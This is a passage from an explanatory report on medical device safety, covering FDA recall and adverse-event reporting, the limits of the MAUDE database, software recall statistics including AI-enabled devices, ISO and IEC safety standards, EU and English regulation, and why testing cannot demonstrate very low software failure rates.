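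Finally, the manufacturer has to correct every affected unit, under the FDA's oversight. The FDA closes a recall when it decides that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts to correct or remove the devices, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress. Some units may still be unrepaired then, so a hospital has to check its own. From fiscal year 2020 to 2024, the FDA also lacked the staff to meet its three-month goal for closing recalls, so a recall could stay open long after the repairs. MedTech Dive reported that officials often had too few people to review manufacturers' progress reports or check repairs in person.

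### Who must report, and how soon

US regulations (21 CFR Parts 803 and 806) set the main reporting deadlines. For adverse events, the deadline is counted from the day the hospital or manufacturer learns of the event, even if the cause is unknown.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death that a device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
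| Hospital | A serious injury of the same kind | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | An event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public | FDA | 5 working days |
| Manufacturer | A correction or removal to reduce a risk to health | FDA | 10 working days after starting it |

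If a patient died on Monday 1 June 2026 and the hospital took all the time allowed, its report would arrive on 15 June. A manufacturer that first heard of the death that day would have until 15 July to report it, more than six weeks after the death, unless the five-day rule applied.

Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. If a pump's battery alarm fails but a nurse notices the flat battery in time and plugs in the pump, the hospital does not have to report the failure, even though a report might warn other hospitals. Health professionals, patients and consumers may also report problems voluntarily, according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* page.

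Some manufacturers do not report problems even when they must. In 2023 an FDA investigator inspecting the maker of a warming blanket for patients with hypothermia learned that some blankets had overheated and burned people. According to GAO, the company had not reported the burns and had no proper procedure for doing so. A hospital searching the FDA's database before the inspection would not have found these burns. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the company began a recall that December.

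### Inquiries by manufacturers and by independent bodies

The manufacturer must investigate each event it reports and evaluate the cause. It is usually best placed to find a programming error, because it has the source code and can compare complaints from many hospitals. It also has the most to lose, because the findings may lead to a recall or a lawsuit. The public seldom sees the full investigation, and much of what is known about the Alaris delays came out only through the SEC's case.

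England has an independent alternative, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which took its present legal form in October 2023. It can enter premises, inspect equipment and require people to provide information. It does not assign blame or liability, and the law restricts disclosure of what witnesses tell it, so that staff can admit mistakes. Organisations that receive its recommendations must reply in writing but need not comply. HSSIB looks for lessons that apply across the health service and can investigate only a small share of incidents, so the investigation of most device failures is left to the hospital and the manufacturer.

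In July 2025 the UK government accepted a proposal to move HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can take action against them. Staff may speak less freely to an investigator who works for the same organisation as the inspectors, even if the legal protection stays the same.

In 2006 a patient at a cancer centre in Edmonton, Canada, received a four-day infusion of the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil in four hours, and died about three weeks later. The Alberta Cancer Board asked the Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada, an independent non-profit organisation, to investigate. The institute published its *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* in 2007.

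The patient was to receive about 115 millilitres over four days from a portable pump, which staff had to program in millilitres an hour. The correct rate was 1.2 millilitres an hour, or 115 divided by 96 hours. A nurse divided by the four days but not by the 24 hours in each day, and got 28.8. The drug label listed both 28.8 millilitres per 24 hours and 1.2 millilitres an hour, so the wrong answer matched a number on the label. A second nurse checked the calculation and missed the error.

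The pump delivered the rate it was set to, so investigators who checked only for a malfunction could have stopped there and recorded the cause as "use error". But another nurse could make the same mistake when doing the same arithmetic from the same label, on a pump that accepted a rate 24 times too high. Correcting or retraining the two nurses would leave that risk in place for everyone else, while a clearer label and a dose limit in the pump would each protect the next patient.

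### What adverse event reports leave out

The FDA has kept its public adverse event reports on devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Officials told GAO that they receive and review 2 to 4 million reports a year. In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which combines reports on drugs, devices and other products, and scheduled it to replace MAUDE in May. Combining the databases may make them easier to search, but events and details that nobody reported will still be missing.

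The reports have led to useful warnings. In 2022 FDA staff reviewed reports of a silicone breathing tube that could block a patient's airway, and wrote to healthcare providers. The manufacturer issued a safety notice two days later, and the FDA classified the recall as Class I. A few similar descriptions were enough to show that someone should examine the tube, even if the reports were incomplete.

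They are much less useful for measuring risk, as the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE)* page acknowledges.

Many events are missing from FDA's MAUDE database. *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2013) cites an earlier study that found 142 malware infections affecting medical devices between 2009 and 2011, none of which was in MAUDE. The database also holds only the last ten years of reports, according to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* page, so a hospital that looks up a 15-year-old pump could miss its early problems.

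Other events appear more than once. The hospital, the manufacturer and the patient's family may each report the same death, with different dates or descriptions. The FDA removes some details before publication, which makes it harder for outsiders to match the reports.

A report does not establish that the device caused harm, and filing one is not an admission that it did, as the law firm Reed Smith notes of the disclaimer on AEMS. Searching the reports for the word "death" would overcount deaths, because a report may contain the word even when the person who filed it does not suspect the device, and the FDA does not classify such a report as a death.

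The database also doesn't record how many devices are in use or how often people use them. Suppose hospitals file 40 reports about pump A, which has 100,000 units in use, and 10 about pump B, which has 5,000. Pump A has more reports but a lower rate, 0.4 per thousand pumps compared with 2 for pump B. Even this comparison is wrong if pump A's users report one problem in ten and pump B's users report every one, because the true rates would then be 4 and 2.

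### The "FDA Determined Cause" field

Entries in the FDA's recall database have a field called "FDA Determined Cause". Despite the field's name, the analysis comes mainly from the manufacturer, and the FDA checks that the reasoning makes sense, according to *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025).

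The cause is recorded as one label from a standard list. *RecallRisk-BERT* (Atalay and Yigit-Sert, 2026) found 43 labels in 54,165 records dated from November 2002 to October 2025. In 28.8 per cent of the records, the cause was "other", pending, under investigation or undetermined.

The label "Software design" gives a hospital very little information, because it does not identify the faulty function, the conditions that trigger the fault, or other products that contain the same code. It would fit both the Tyler fault on the Therac-25, in which the program missed a quick edit, and the Yakima fault, in which a counter returned to zero. It would also fit a program that exactly followed incorrect requirements. Engineers would need different tests to find each of these faults and different changes to prevent them.

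The FDA does not always label software problems as software. A search for that label would have missed both Alaris recalls for the silent battery alarm, which the FDA labelled "use error" and "device design".

The labels are hard to predict even from the recall notices. Atalay and Yigit-Sert sorted the labels into nine groups and trained a language model to predict the group from the recall text and device type. The model scored 0.73, where 1 is perfect, on a random sample of records, but only 0.29 when it was trained on records from before May 2021 and tested on later ones. The random test may have been too easy, because records from the same recall could have been in both the training and test sets. Wording and labelling may also have changed over time.

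Atalay and Yigit-Sert also found only a weak association between a recall's cause group and its class (0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a hospital cannot use the recorded cause to judge how urgent a recall is.

### Counting software recalls

The share of recalls attributed to software rose in early studies, from 6 per cent in 1983–1997 to 11.3 per cent in 1999–2005, according to a paper published by the National Academies.

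Alemzadeh and colleagues studied recalls from 2006 to 2011, starting with 13,413 records. A single recall can produce several records because each model may have its own, so they merged records that gave the same reason, leaving 5,294 recalls. They searched the reasons for 461 computer-related words, found 4,200 possible cases, and read these to remove irrelevant ones. They also searched product names and corrective actions, which added 94 cases they had missed with the word list.

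Computer-related failures, a category that included circuit boards, sensors and batteries, led to 1,210 recalls. Software accounted for 778 of these, or 14.7 per cent of all recalls in the period. Many more devices came to contain software, and the research teams defined a software failure in different ways, so the rise from 6 per cent does not show that medical software became less reliable.

Chen and colleagues assembled a much larger set of 43,100 recalls from the FDA's public data on devices with 510(k) clearance. Of these, 9,639 mentioned software in the device name, the product description, the reason, the recorded cause or a related field. Software design was the most common recorded cause in this group, with 3,103 recalls (32 per cent), followed by general device design with 15 per cent.

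The 32 per cent figure covers recalls that mention software, whether or not a software fault caused them. Only 39 per cent of these recalls have one of the software labels. Some of the rest may involve a program that worked properly in a device with a faulty part, and others may be software faults under a vaguer label.

Chen and colleagues searched the cause field for the word "software", so this group was bound to contain as many recalls with software labels as the full set. They took the match as some reassurance that their search had missed nothing, but it would still have missed a recall whose record mentioned only "firmware" or "unexpected shutdown".

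Chen and colleagues almost certainly reached their total of 43,100 by counting product records, so a recall of ten models could count ten times. The FDA oversaw 3,934 device recalls in the five fiscal years to September 2024, according to GAO, and at that pace 43,100 recalls would take about 55 years. The public recall database starts in November 2002, so the "27 years" in their title seems to describe the period in which the FDA authorised the AI devices, from 1997 to March 2024.

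### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Three recent studies counted recalls of devices on the FDA's list of products that use artificial intelligence. Most of these products analyse medical images. Chen and colleagues found 162 recalls among 878 devices, and software design was the recorded cause of 42 per cent of the recalls.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of them a total of 113 times. Based on the stated reasons, Lin and colleagues attributed 85 of the recalls to software, including recalls for wrong doses and scans that went missing. They also found 489 adverse event reports covering 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

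*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 43.

| Study | AI-enabled devices | Recalls | Share due to software | How the researchers decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | 162 | 46% | All software labels in the FDA's cause field |
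| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 113, of 40 devices | 75% | Their own reading of the reasons |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 devices recalled | Not calculated | Not applicable |

The difference between 46 and 75 per cent probably comes mostly from the methods. In Chen and colleagues' data, 23 per cent of the recalls were still "under investigation by firm", and someone reading the full reasons for those recalls could have recognised some as software problems. But reading the reasons also involves judgement, and Lin and colleagues counted one recall for poorly documented quality procedures as a software recall.

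The recalls in Lin and colleagues' list do not show that the AI itself was at fault. Many concern ordinary failures, such as a program that starts too slowly or sends data to the wrong place, and a few concern grease or a cracked handle.

Among the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. This probably understates the usual delay, because a device authorised in 2023 could be counted only if its manufacturer recalled it quickly.

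Ren and colleagues also estimated which features were associated with a higher risk of recall. Products that combined software with hardware had about 4.5 times the risk of software alone (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 10.7), which is unsurprising, since they have more parts that can fail. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.4 times the risk of devices with a study, but the interval ran from 0.8 to 3.5, so the data are also compatible with no difference. The paper's summary reports this as an increased risk, which is a stronger claim than the interval supports. Ren and colleagues had required only an 80 per cent probability that the risk was higher.

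Ren and colleagues found no matching report in MAUDE or in a collection of safety notices from 18 European countries for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Lin and colleagues found no adverse event reports for 26 of their 40. The researchers matched reports by product name or clearance number, so they may have missed some. Even so, a hospital that waited for adverse event reports before taking a device's problems seriously would apparently have had no warning of many of these recalls.

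### Why recall counts do not measure danger

Manufacturers identified the problem in 96 per cent of the recalls that GAO studied. The FDA identified it in 145 of the 3,934, asked for a recall once and ordered none. It has ordered a device recall only four times, most recently in 1992. The number of recalls therefore depends heavily on how hard manufacturers look for faults and how readily they act on them. The company with the overheating blankets issued no recall for that fault while it was failing to report burns.

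One device accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls in Lin and colleagues' study, and four devices accounted for nearly half. The recall count alone is not enough to tell whether the device with 27 recalls is badly made or is a complicated system whose manufacturer corrects every small error it finds.

The ranking of causes depends on whether recalls or devices are counted. In Alemzadeh and colleagues' data, software caused 64 per cent of the computer-related recalls, but those recalls covered only 19 per cent of the devices affected. Hardware caused 15 per cent of the recalls, which covered 35 per cent of the devices. Software caused 14 of the 42 computer-related recalls in Class I.

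Even a count limited to Class I recalls gives small and large recalls the same weight. Hamilton's recall of the C6 ventilator, which could affect 68 devices, counts as one, and so does its recall for the 91-day fault, which covered more than 21,000 devices in the United States. If the researcher counts product records instead, the recall for the 91-day fault may count as four because it involved four models.

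## What safety standards require of manufacturers

Safety standards set out what a manufacturer should do before a device fails, whereas adverse event reports and recalls come afterwards. Committees of national experts write the standards for two organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Several standards apply to a ventilator at once, and it is easiest to see how they fit together by applying them to a single hazard, such as a ventilator that stops without anyone noticing.

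### Judging the risk under ISO 14971

ISO 14971 (third edition, 2019) covers risk management. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that the standard defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A ventilator that very occasionally injures someone can therefore count as safe if the manufacturer can justify the remaining risk.

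The manufacturer starts from the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse, then lists the hazards. In the standard's model, which *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) describes, a hazard leads through a sequence of events to a hazardous situation, which can result in harm. For the ventilator, the chain might run as follows:

1. The hazard is that ventilation can stop.
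2. One night the program halts. An alarm sounds, but the nurse is in another room with the door closed.
3. The hazardous situation is a sedated patient who is receiving no breaths while nobody knows.
4. The harm is brain damage or death.

Manufacturers often split the probability of harm into two parts, P = P₁ × P₂, where P₁ is the chance that a hazardous situation arises and P₂ is the chance that it then causes harm. As an invented example, suppose that ventilation stops during 1 in 1,000 patient stays, that staff miss the alarm 1 time in 50, and that half of the patients whose alarm is missed suffer serious harm. P₁, the chance that ventilation stops and staff miss the alarm, is then 1 in 50,000. P₂ is 1 in 2, so P is 1 in 100,000.

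This calculation assumes that the alarm still works when ventilation stops. If the same program controls both, one fault may silence the alarm as well. If staff then miss nine stops out of ten, P rises to about 1 in 2,200, or 45 times the earlier figure, even though the program fails no more often.

The manufacturer then chooses controls. ISO 14971 puts safer design first, protective measures such as alarms second, and warnings and instructions last. Hamilton's advice to restart its ventilators every 28 days was an instruction, so it protected patients only if staff remembered it. The manufacturer must check that each control works and creates no new hazard, judge the remaining risk, and keep collecting information after the device goes on sale.

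Under ISO 14971, each manufacturer decides what level of risk is acceptable, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about the same ventilator. A regulator may reject a manufacturer's reasoning, as the FDA did when BD assessed the Alaris pump as safe despite its known flaws.

### Why nobody knows how often software will fail

The least reliable number in the example is the 1 in 1,000 chance that ventilation stops. A manufacturer can measure how often valves fail by running many of them until they wear out, but it cannot test software this way. The chance of failure also depends on how people use the device. The 91-day fault could never occur in a hospital that restarted its Hamilton ventilators every month, but it may have been close to certain in one that never restarted them.

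The number of defects in a program is a poor guide to how often it will fail. The Johner Institute, a consultancy that trains and advises device manufacturers, cites a figure of 1.4 critical defects per 1,000 lines of code for a safety-critical system, or 140 in a program of 100,000 lines. It also cites an estimate of more than a million defects in the Windows XP operating system, which still ran for an average of 300 hours between failures.

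The first edition of the software standard IEC 62304, published in 2006, avoided the problem by having manufacturers assume a 100 per cent probability of software failure. Some took this to mean that harm was also certain. Medical Device HQ's *An Overview of the IEC 62304 Standard and Software Safety Classifications* calls this one of the most misunderstood points in the field. In the invented example, if ventilation is certain to stop but staff respond to 49 alarms out of 50, P is 1 in 100, which is far too high to accept. Better programming cannot reduce P, because the calculation already assumes that the program fails. The manufacturer can reduce it only with protection that still works after a failure, such as a louder alarm or a backup source of breaths.

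A 2015 amendment limited the 100 per cent assumption to grading the software by the harm it could do. Manufacturers may use a more realistic estimate elsewhere in the risk analysis. The Johner Institute suggests that new software should fail in no more than 1 use in 100 if the manufacturer develops it well and its tests run nearly all of the code. The institute gives no direct data for this limit. If one "use" is one patient's stay, a ventilator that only just met the limit would cause serious harm to 1 patient in 10,000 under the other assumptions above, ten times as many as in the original example.

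### IEC 62304: more work where software can kill

IEC 62304 covers how a manufacturer develops and maintains software, and the amount of work depends on the worst harm the software could contribute to. The Johner Institute summarises the three classes:

| Class | Worst harm | Development work the manufacturer must document |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury, or only an acceptable risk | Requirements, tests of the whole system, release |
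| B | Injury that is not serious | As for A, plus the software's overall structure and tests of its parts |
| C | Death or serious injury | As for B, plus the detailed design |

The institute gives ventilation control as an example of class C. Software that nobody has classified also counts as class C by default.

A manufacturer can lower the software's safety class by adding protection outside the software, such as a mechanical limit or a second computer that checks the first and intervenes. A monitoring routine inside the same software may be useful but does not lower the class, because a fault could disable both the routine and the function it monitors. AECL did the reverse with the Therac-25 when it moved protection from independent circuits into the program.

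Parts of a program can have different classes if the manufacturer shows that they are independent, although the highest class still applies to the whole system. A manufacturer might want to put the part of a ventilator's software that sends data to the patient record in a lower class than the part that delivers breaths. The bellavista fault shows the risk, because any claim that these two parts were independent in that ventilator would have been wrong.

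Once software is released, IEC's *Medical device software* (2006) requires the manufacturer to have a maintenance plan, control every change and follow a procedure for resolving problems. Its clause headings list the steps. If a hospital complains that a ventilator stopped, the manufacturer writes a problem report, investigates and informs the people concerned. Any repair goes through change control, and the manufacturer then verifies that it worked. The manufacturer also analyses its problem reports for trends, which could reveal that several stopped ventilators had all been running for three months.

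IEC 62304 does not cover validation and final release of the device, when the manufacturer has to show that the finished product meets its users' needs. A company could follow the standard carefully and still build the wrong program because its requirements were incomplete, the kind of error that most concerned Leveson. Manufacturers have to catch such errors by following other standards, and regulators by reviewing the device.

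The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, with its 2015 amendment, is still the current version. A second edition, which a standards body's project page lists as *Health software*, was in draft in mid-2026. The Johner Institute reports that the draft would reduce the standard's three safety classes to two. According to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, publication may be delayed until 2029.

### Standards for electrical equipment, alarms and ventilators

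IEC 60601-1 covers the basic safety and essential performance of electrical medical equipment. Essential performance means the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk, such as a ventilator's delivery of breaths or the alarm that warns when delivery fails. Companion standards cover particular subjects, including alarms (IEC 60601-1-8) and usability (IEC 60601-1-6).

Ventilators for intensive care also have their own standard, ISO 80601-2-12, which treats them as life-sustaining. Its third edition, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2023), replaced the 2020 edition and added requirements for how a ventilator recovers, for cybersecurity and for screens that staff can read while wearing protective equipment. It also has a clause on a patient's own breathing when ventilation is lost.

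A laboratory can test many of the requirements in these documents. A tester can block a tube and time the alarm, or compare the volume delivered with the volume set. To check for a ventilator that stops unnoticed, the tester could halt the ventilation controller and see whether an alarm sounds, how soon, and whether staff can hear it from the corridor.

Equipment must stay safe in a "single fault condition", which IEC 60601-1 defines as a condition in which one means of reducing a risk is defective or one abnormal condition is present. Testers can easily apply this rule to a broken wire or a stuck valve, but they find it harder to apply to software. *On Medical Device Software CE Compliance and Conformity Assessment* (2021) reports that there is no generally accepted definition of a single fault condition for software.

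How a manufacturer defines a single fault affects the design. If one wrong value in memory counts as the fault, a routine elsewhere in the program might detect it and restore the correct value. If a crash of the whole program counts, the ventilator needs an alarm that runs on separate hardware. The broader definition is safer for a ventilator because whole programs sometimes stop, as the bellavista's ventilation software did.

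### What is law, and what is only advice

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary until a law or contract makes them binding. The IEC leaves product certification to independent bodies. The FDA recognises some standards, including ISO 14971 and IEC 62304, which lets manufacturers cite them as evidence in their applications. In the European Union, a device is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements if its manufacturer follows a standard listed for that purpose.

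| Document | Current version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971, risk management | 2019 | Voluntary standard |
| IEC 62304, software | 2006, amended 2015 | Voluntary standard |
| IEC 60601-1, electrical equipment | 2005, amended 2012 and 2020 | Voluntary standard |
| IEC 60601-1-8, alarms | 2006, amended 2012 and 2020 | Voluntary standard |
| ISO 80601-2-12, intensive care ventilators | 2023 | Voluntary standard |
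| ISO 13485, quality management | 2016 | Binding in the US through the quality regulation |
| US Quality Management System Regulation | In force since 2 February 2026 | Law |
| FDA guidance on software in applications | 2023 | Advice |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In effect since 2021 | Law |
| DCB0129, clinical risk management in England | Version 4.2, 2018 | NHS bodies must "have regard to" it |

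ISO 13485 covers the manufacturer's quality management system, including its procedures for design, purchasing, production, complaints and corrections. If a hospital reports that a ventilator stopped, these procedures should ensure that the report reaches someone who can investigate it. AECL had no such procedure when the physicist in Marietta called about the Therac-25.

The US quality regulation now incorporates ISO 13485 by reference, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). In a note added to its software guidance, the FDA judged the requirements of ISO 13485, taken as a whole, "substantially similar" to those of the old regulation. An FDA spokesperson told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that the new rule makes risk management more explicit throughout.

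### What reviewers and inspectors see

An FDA reviewer examines the manufacturer's application before the device goes on sale. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) recommends "Enhanced" documentation if a software failure could create a situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury, and "Basic" documentation for other devices. For a ventilator, the reviewer would normally receive the risk analysis, the software's requirements and design, test results for its parts and the whole, and a list of known, unfixed faults. The FDA's list does not include the source code. Section 524B adds separate security documents for networked devices.

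Manufacturers have to choose between the FDA's Basic and Enhanced documentation levels as if the device had no risk controls. Under IEC 62304, however, protections outside the software can lower the software's safety class. A company that adds a hardware interlock might therefore have less development work to document under IEC 62304 but still have to submit Enhanced documentation to the FDA.

FDA inspectors visit the company and can examine records that were not in an application, such as complaints, repairs and changes made since the device went on sale. In February 2026 the agency replaced the inspection method it had used under the old regulation, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026). IntuitionLabs reports that inspectors can now also see a company's internal audits, its audits of suppliers and the minutes of management reviews. These records might show,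 for example, that long before executives acted, they had heard about an alarm that failed to sound. An ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt a manufacturer from inspection.

Reviewers and inspectors rely on traceability, the links between each hazard, its controls and the software that implements them. An inspector could pick the hazard "ventilation stops" from the risk analysis and ask for the requirement that an alarm sound, the code that triggers the alarm and the test that showed it worked. If any of these is missing, the company cannot show that it controlled the hazard. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026), which proposes a design for hospital AI systems, argues that the standards together imply such links and that improvised systems rarely have them.

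### Europe's outside assessors

The EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use, and to reduce the risks from a single fault. In the EU, notified bodies review ventilators, rather than a central agency like the FDA. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The manufacturer hires one to examine the technical documents and audit the quality system. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues the certificate that the manufacturer needs before it can put the CE mark on the ventilator and sell it.

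MedTech Dive reported that there were 51 notified bodies in October 2025. An early shortage of these bodies contributed to long delays, and some devices have until 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, to meet the regulation. Hospitals may therefore still buy devices that nobody has assessed under the current rules.

Manufacturers pay these assessors, so an assessor has some commercial reason not to be the strictest. National authorities supervise the assessors to counter this, but not uniformly. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would tighten this supervision, make audits more flexible and lighten some requirements. According to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), member states broadly supported the aims, but several were wary of the simplifications' combined effect. The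 European Parliament plans to vote on its position in early 2027, so the existing regulation still applies.

### DCB0129 in England

DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health IT systems used in England to assess the risks their products pose to patients and to appoint a clinical safety officer. It has included medical devices since 2018. For example, a company that sells software to display ventilator alarms on a central screen must assess the risk that the software drops a message, because a nurse at the screen may then not learn that a patient's ventilator has stopped. Hospitals have a companion standard, DCB0160.

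NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists the three documents a reviewer sees: a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. The log tracks each hazard from discovery to the monitoring of its controls. The safety case is a form of assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

NHS England's guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, calls compliance with the standard "legally required". But its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says health bodies must for now "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to bind both health bodies and IT suppliers. Suppliers may already have little choice, since an NHS hospital can refuse to buy a product without the documents.

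All 11 focus groups that NHS England held on the standards in 2025 wanted the requirements to remain mandatory, but participants consistently found the current compliance checks insufficient. These checks matter because a hazard log does little for patients unless someone outside the company reviews it critically.

### Devices that use machine learning

A manufacturer may want to retrain a machine-learning program repeatedly as it gathers data, and a new FDA application for each version could take months. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the FDA agree to a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. The law covers devices in general, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives specific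 advice for those that use AI.

A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. A hypothetical program might learn from recordings of pressure and flow to recognise when a patient has stopped receiving breaths. Its plan might allow retraining on new recordings, provided that each version recognises at least 995 of 1,000 test cases and gives no more false alarms than the version before. The manufacturer could not release a version under the plan if it recognised only 990. If the FDA had agreed only to use in adults, the manufacturer would need to submit a new application for a version for newborns.

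The test cases matter as much as the threshold. If the company tests the program on the same 1,000 recordings each time, it may gradually adapt the program to them, and the score could rise while performance on new patients stays the same or falls. A plan also cannot cover repairing a fault that nobody foresaw. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the FDA's advice also covers when a change still requires a new submission.

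In Europe, manufacturers of "high-risk" AI systems have duties under the AI Act in addition to those in the Medical Device Regulation. An AI component of a device is high-risk if it is a safety component and the device needs outside assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set 2 August 2028 as the start date for these duties for medical devices. It also clarified that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health or property. The hypothetical alarm program would qualify, but a feature that only rearranged the ventilator's screen for convenience would not.

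A system already on the market by August 2028 must comply only if its design changes significantly from then on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which could affect devices in publicly run hospitals.

Some manufacturers may struggle to find an assessor in time. Existing notified bodies can assess high-risk AI under certain conditions from 27 July 2026 until January 2028, about six months before the duties begin. After that, they need a designation under the AI Act. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, complains that legislators let almost two years pass without making such designations possible. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, so the duties manufacturers are preparing for may change before they take effect.

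### Is a good process evidence of a safe device?

IEC 62304 and ISO 13485 mainly require manufacturers to plan, check and record their work. Neither limits how often a ventilator's program may stop. Critics argue that a company can therefore keep excellent records and still make a dangerous device. The Johner Institute, which is paid to help companies comply, warns against treating IEC 62304 as best practice and considers it a bare minimum.

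In *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that the software in artificial organs rarely has to meet the standard expected of aircraft software, although its failure can be as serious. They say testing finds only the failures somebody thought of in advance, and they want manufacturers to add mathematical proof to the work that IEC 62304 already requires. Some of them work for Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in such proofs.

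*Translating a VDM Model of a Medical Device into Kapture* (2025) points out that serious software failures have continued despite IEC 62304, and cites the Tandem app that drained insulin pumps' batteries. The example shows that the standard does not prevent every failure. Estimating how many failures it has prevented would require a comparison with similar devices whose manufacturers did not follow it.

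Defenders of these rules reply that a regulator has to decide before patients are hurt, when it has no injury figures. A reviewer cannot test every path through a program, but can check whether the manufacturer looked for hazards, tested its controls and kept track of changes. The FDA is suspicious of design records written long after the work, because they may mean that the company did not have control of the design at the time. BD's long-delayed Alaris repair showed that records also have a practical use.

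Inspecting a manufacturer's records is the strongest defence when the inspector understands the device well enough to question them. Suppose a company tests a ventilator update thoroughly, but never with the data port set to HL7, the setting that stops the ventilator. Every test has a plan, a result and a signature, so an inspector who checks only that the documents are complete will find nothing wrong. Asking which port settings the company tested might reveal the omission.

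## What testing, proof and assurance cases can show

A company that tests every port setting on a ventilator still has to decide how long to run each test, which depends on how rare a failure it wants to rule out.

### Counting failure-free hours

Suppose a ventilator's software fails at a constant rate of λ failures an hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), which is about 5 per cent when λT = 3. A manufacturer that has seen no failures in T hours can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/T. To show that the rate is below one per million hours, the manufacturer needs about 3 million failure-free hours. Running day and night, 1,000 ventilators would take 125 days to reach that total. If one fails during the test, the manufacturer needs about 4.7 million hours in total.

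Even if a ventilator fails only once per million hours, a patient who spends ten days (240 hours) on it has about a 1 in 4,200 chance of a failure during that time. If 100,000 of these machines are running at any moment, one fails every ten hours on average.

Testing cannot establish very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, the kind of target that engineers set for aircraft controls. Testers would wait an average of 10 billion hours to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. AECL claimed that the Therac-25's computer would select the wrong mode four times in a billion. Testing that claim would have taken about 750 million correct selections in a row.

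Some engineers hoped to avoid lengthy testing by measuring how quickly a program becomes more reliable as its developers remove bugs, then extending the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program. The trend implied that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest", but a modest claim can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a company that only follows a standard may miss a chance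 to reduce risk. This applies well to ventilators and pumps, because a manufacturer with thousands of devices in use can measure a rate of one failure per million hours, provided that it reliably learns of failures.

### Faults that testing hours do not reach

The 3/T rule assumes a constant failure rate. If 1,000 devices each run for 1,000 hours without failing, the rule gives an upper limit of three failures per million hours. But that test would miss a fault that appears after 91 days (2,184 hours) of running, like the one in the Hamilton ventilators. One device running for 92 days in the right mode would reveal the fault, while testing 10,000 devices for 1,000 hours each would not, even though it would lower the calculated limit to 0.3 per million hours.

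Butler and Finelli note that a failure rate requires even more testing if it changes with running time, because testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time. A tester can sometimes shorten the test by setting a device's internal timer forward to day 90. This works only for timers the tester knows about, and it would miss a fault caused by memory slowly filling up.

Testing hours also count only if the conditions resemble those in which people will use the device. Suppose a ventilator runs for 3 million hours without failure, but only 1 per cent of those hours are in its setting for newborns. Those 30,000 hours support a limit of one failure per 10,000 hours in that setting, compared with one per million hours if all the testing had counted.

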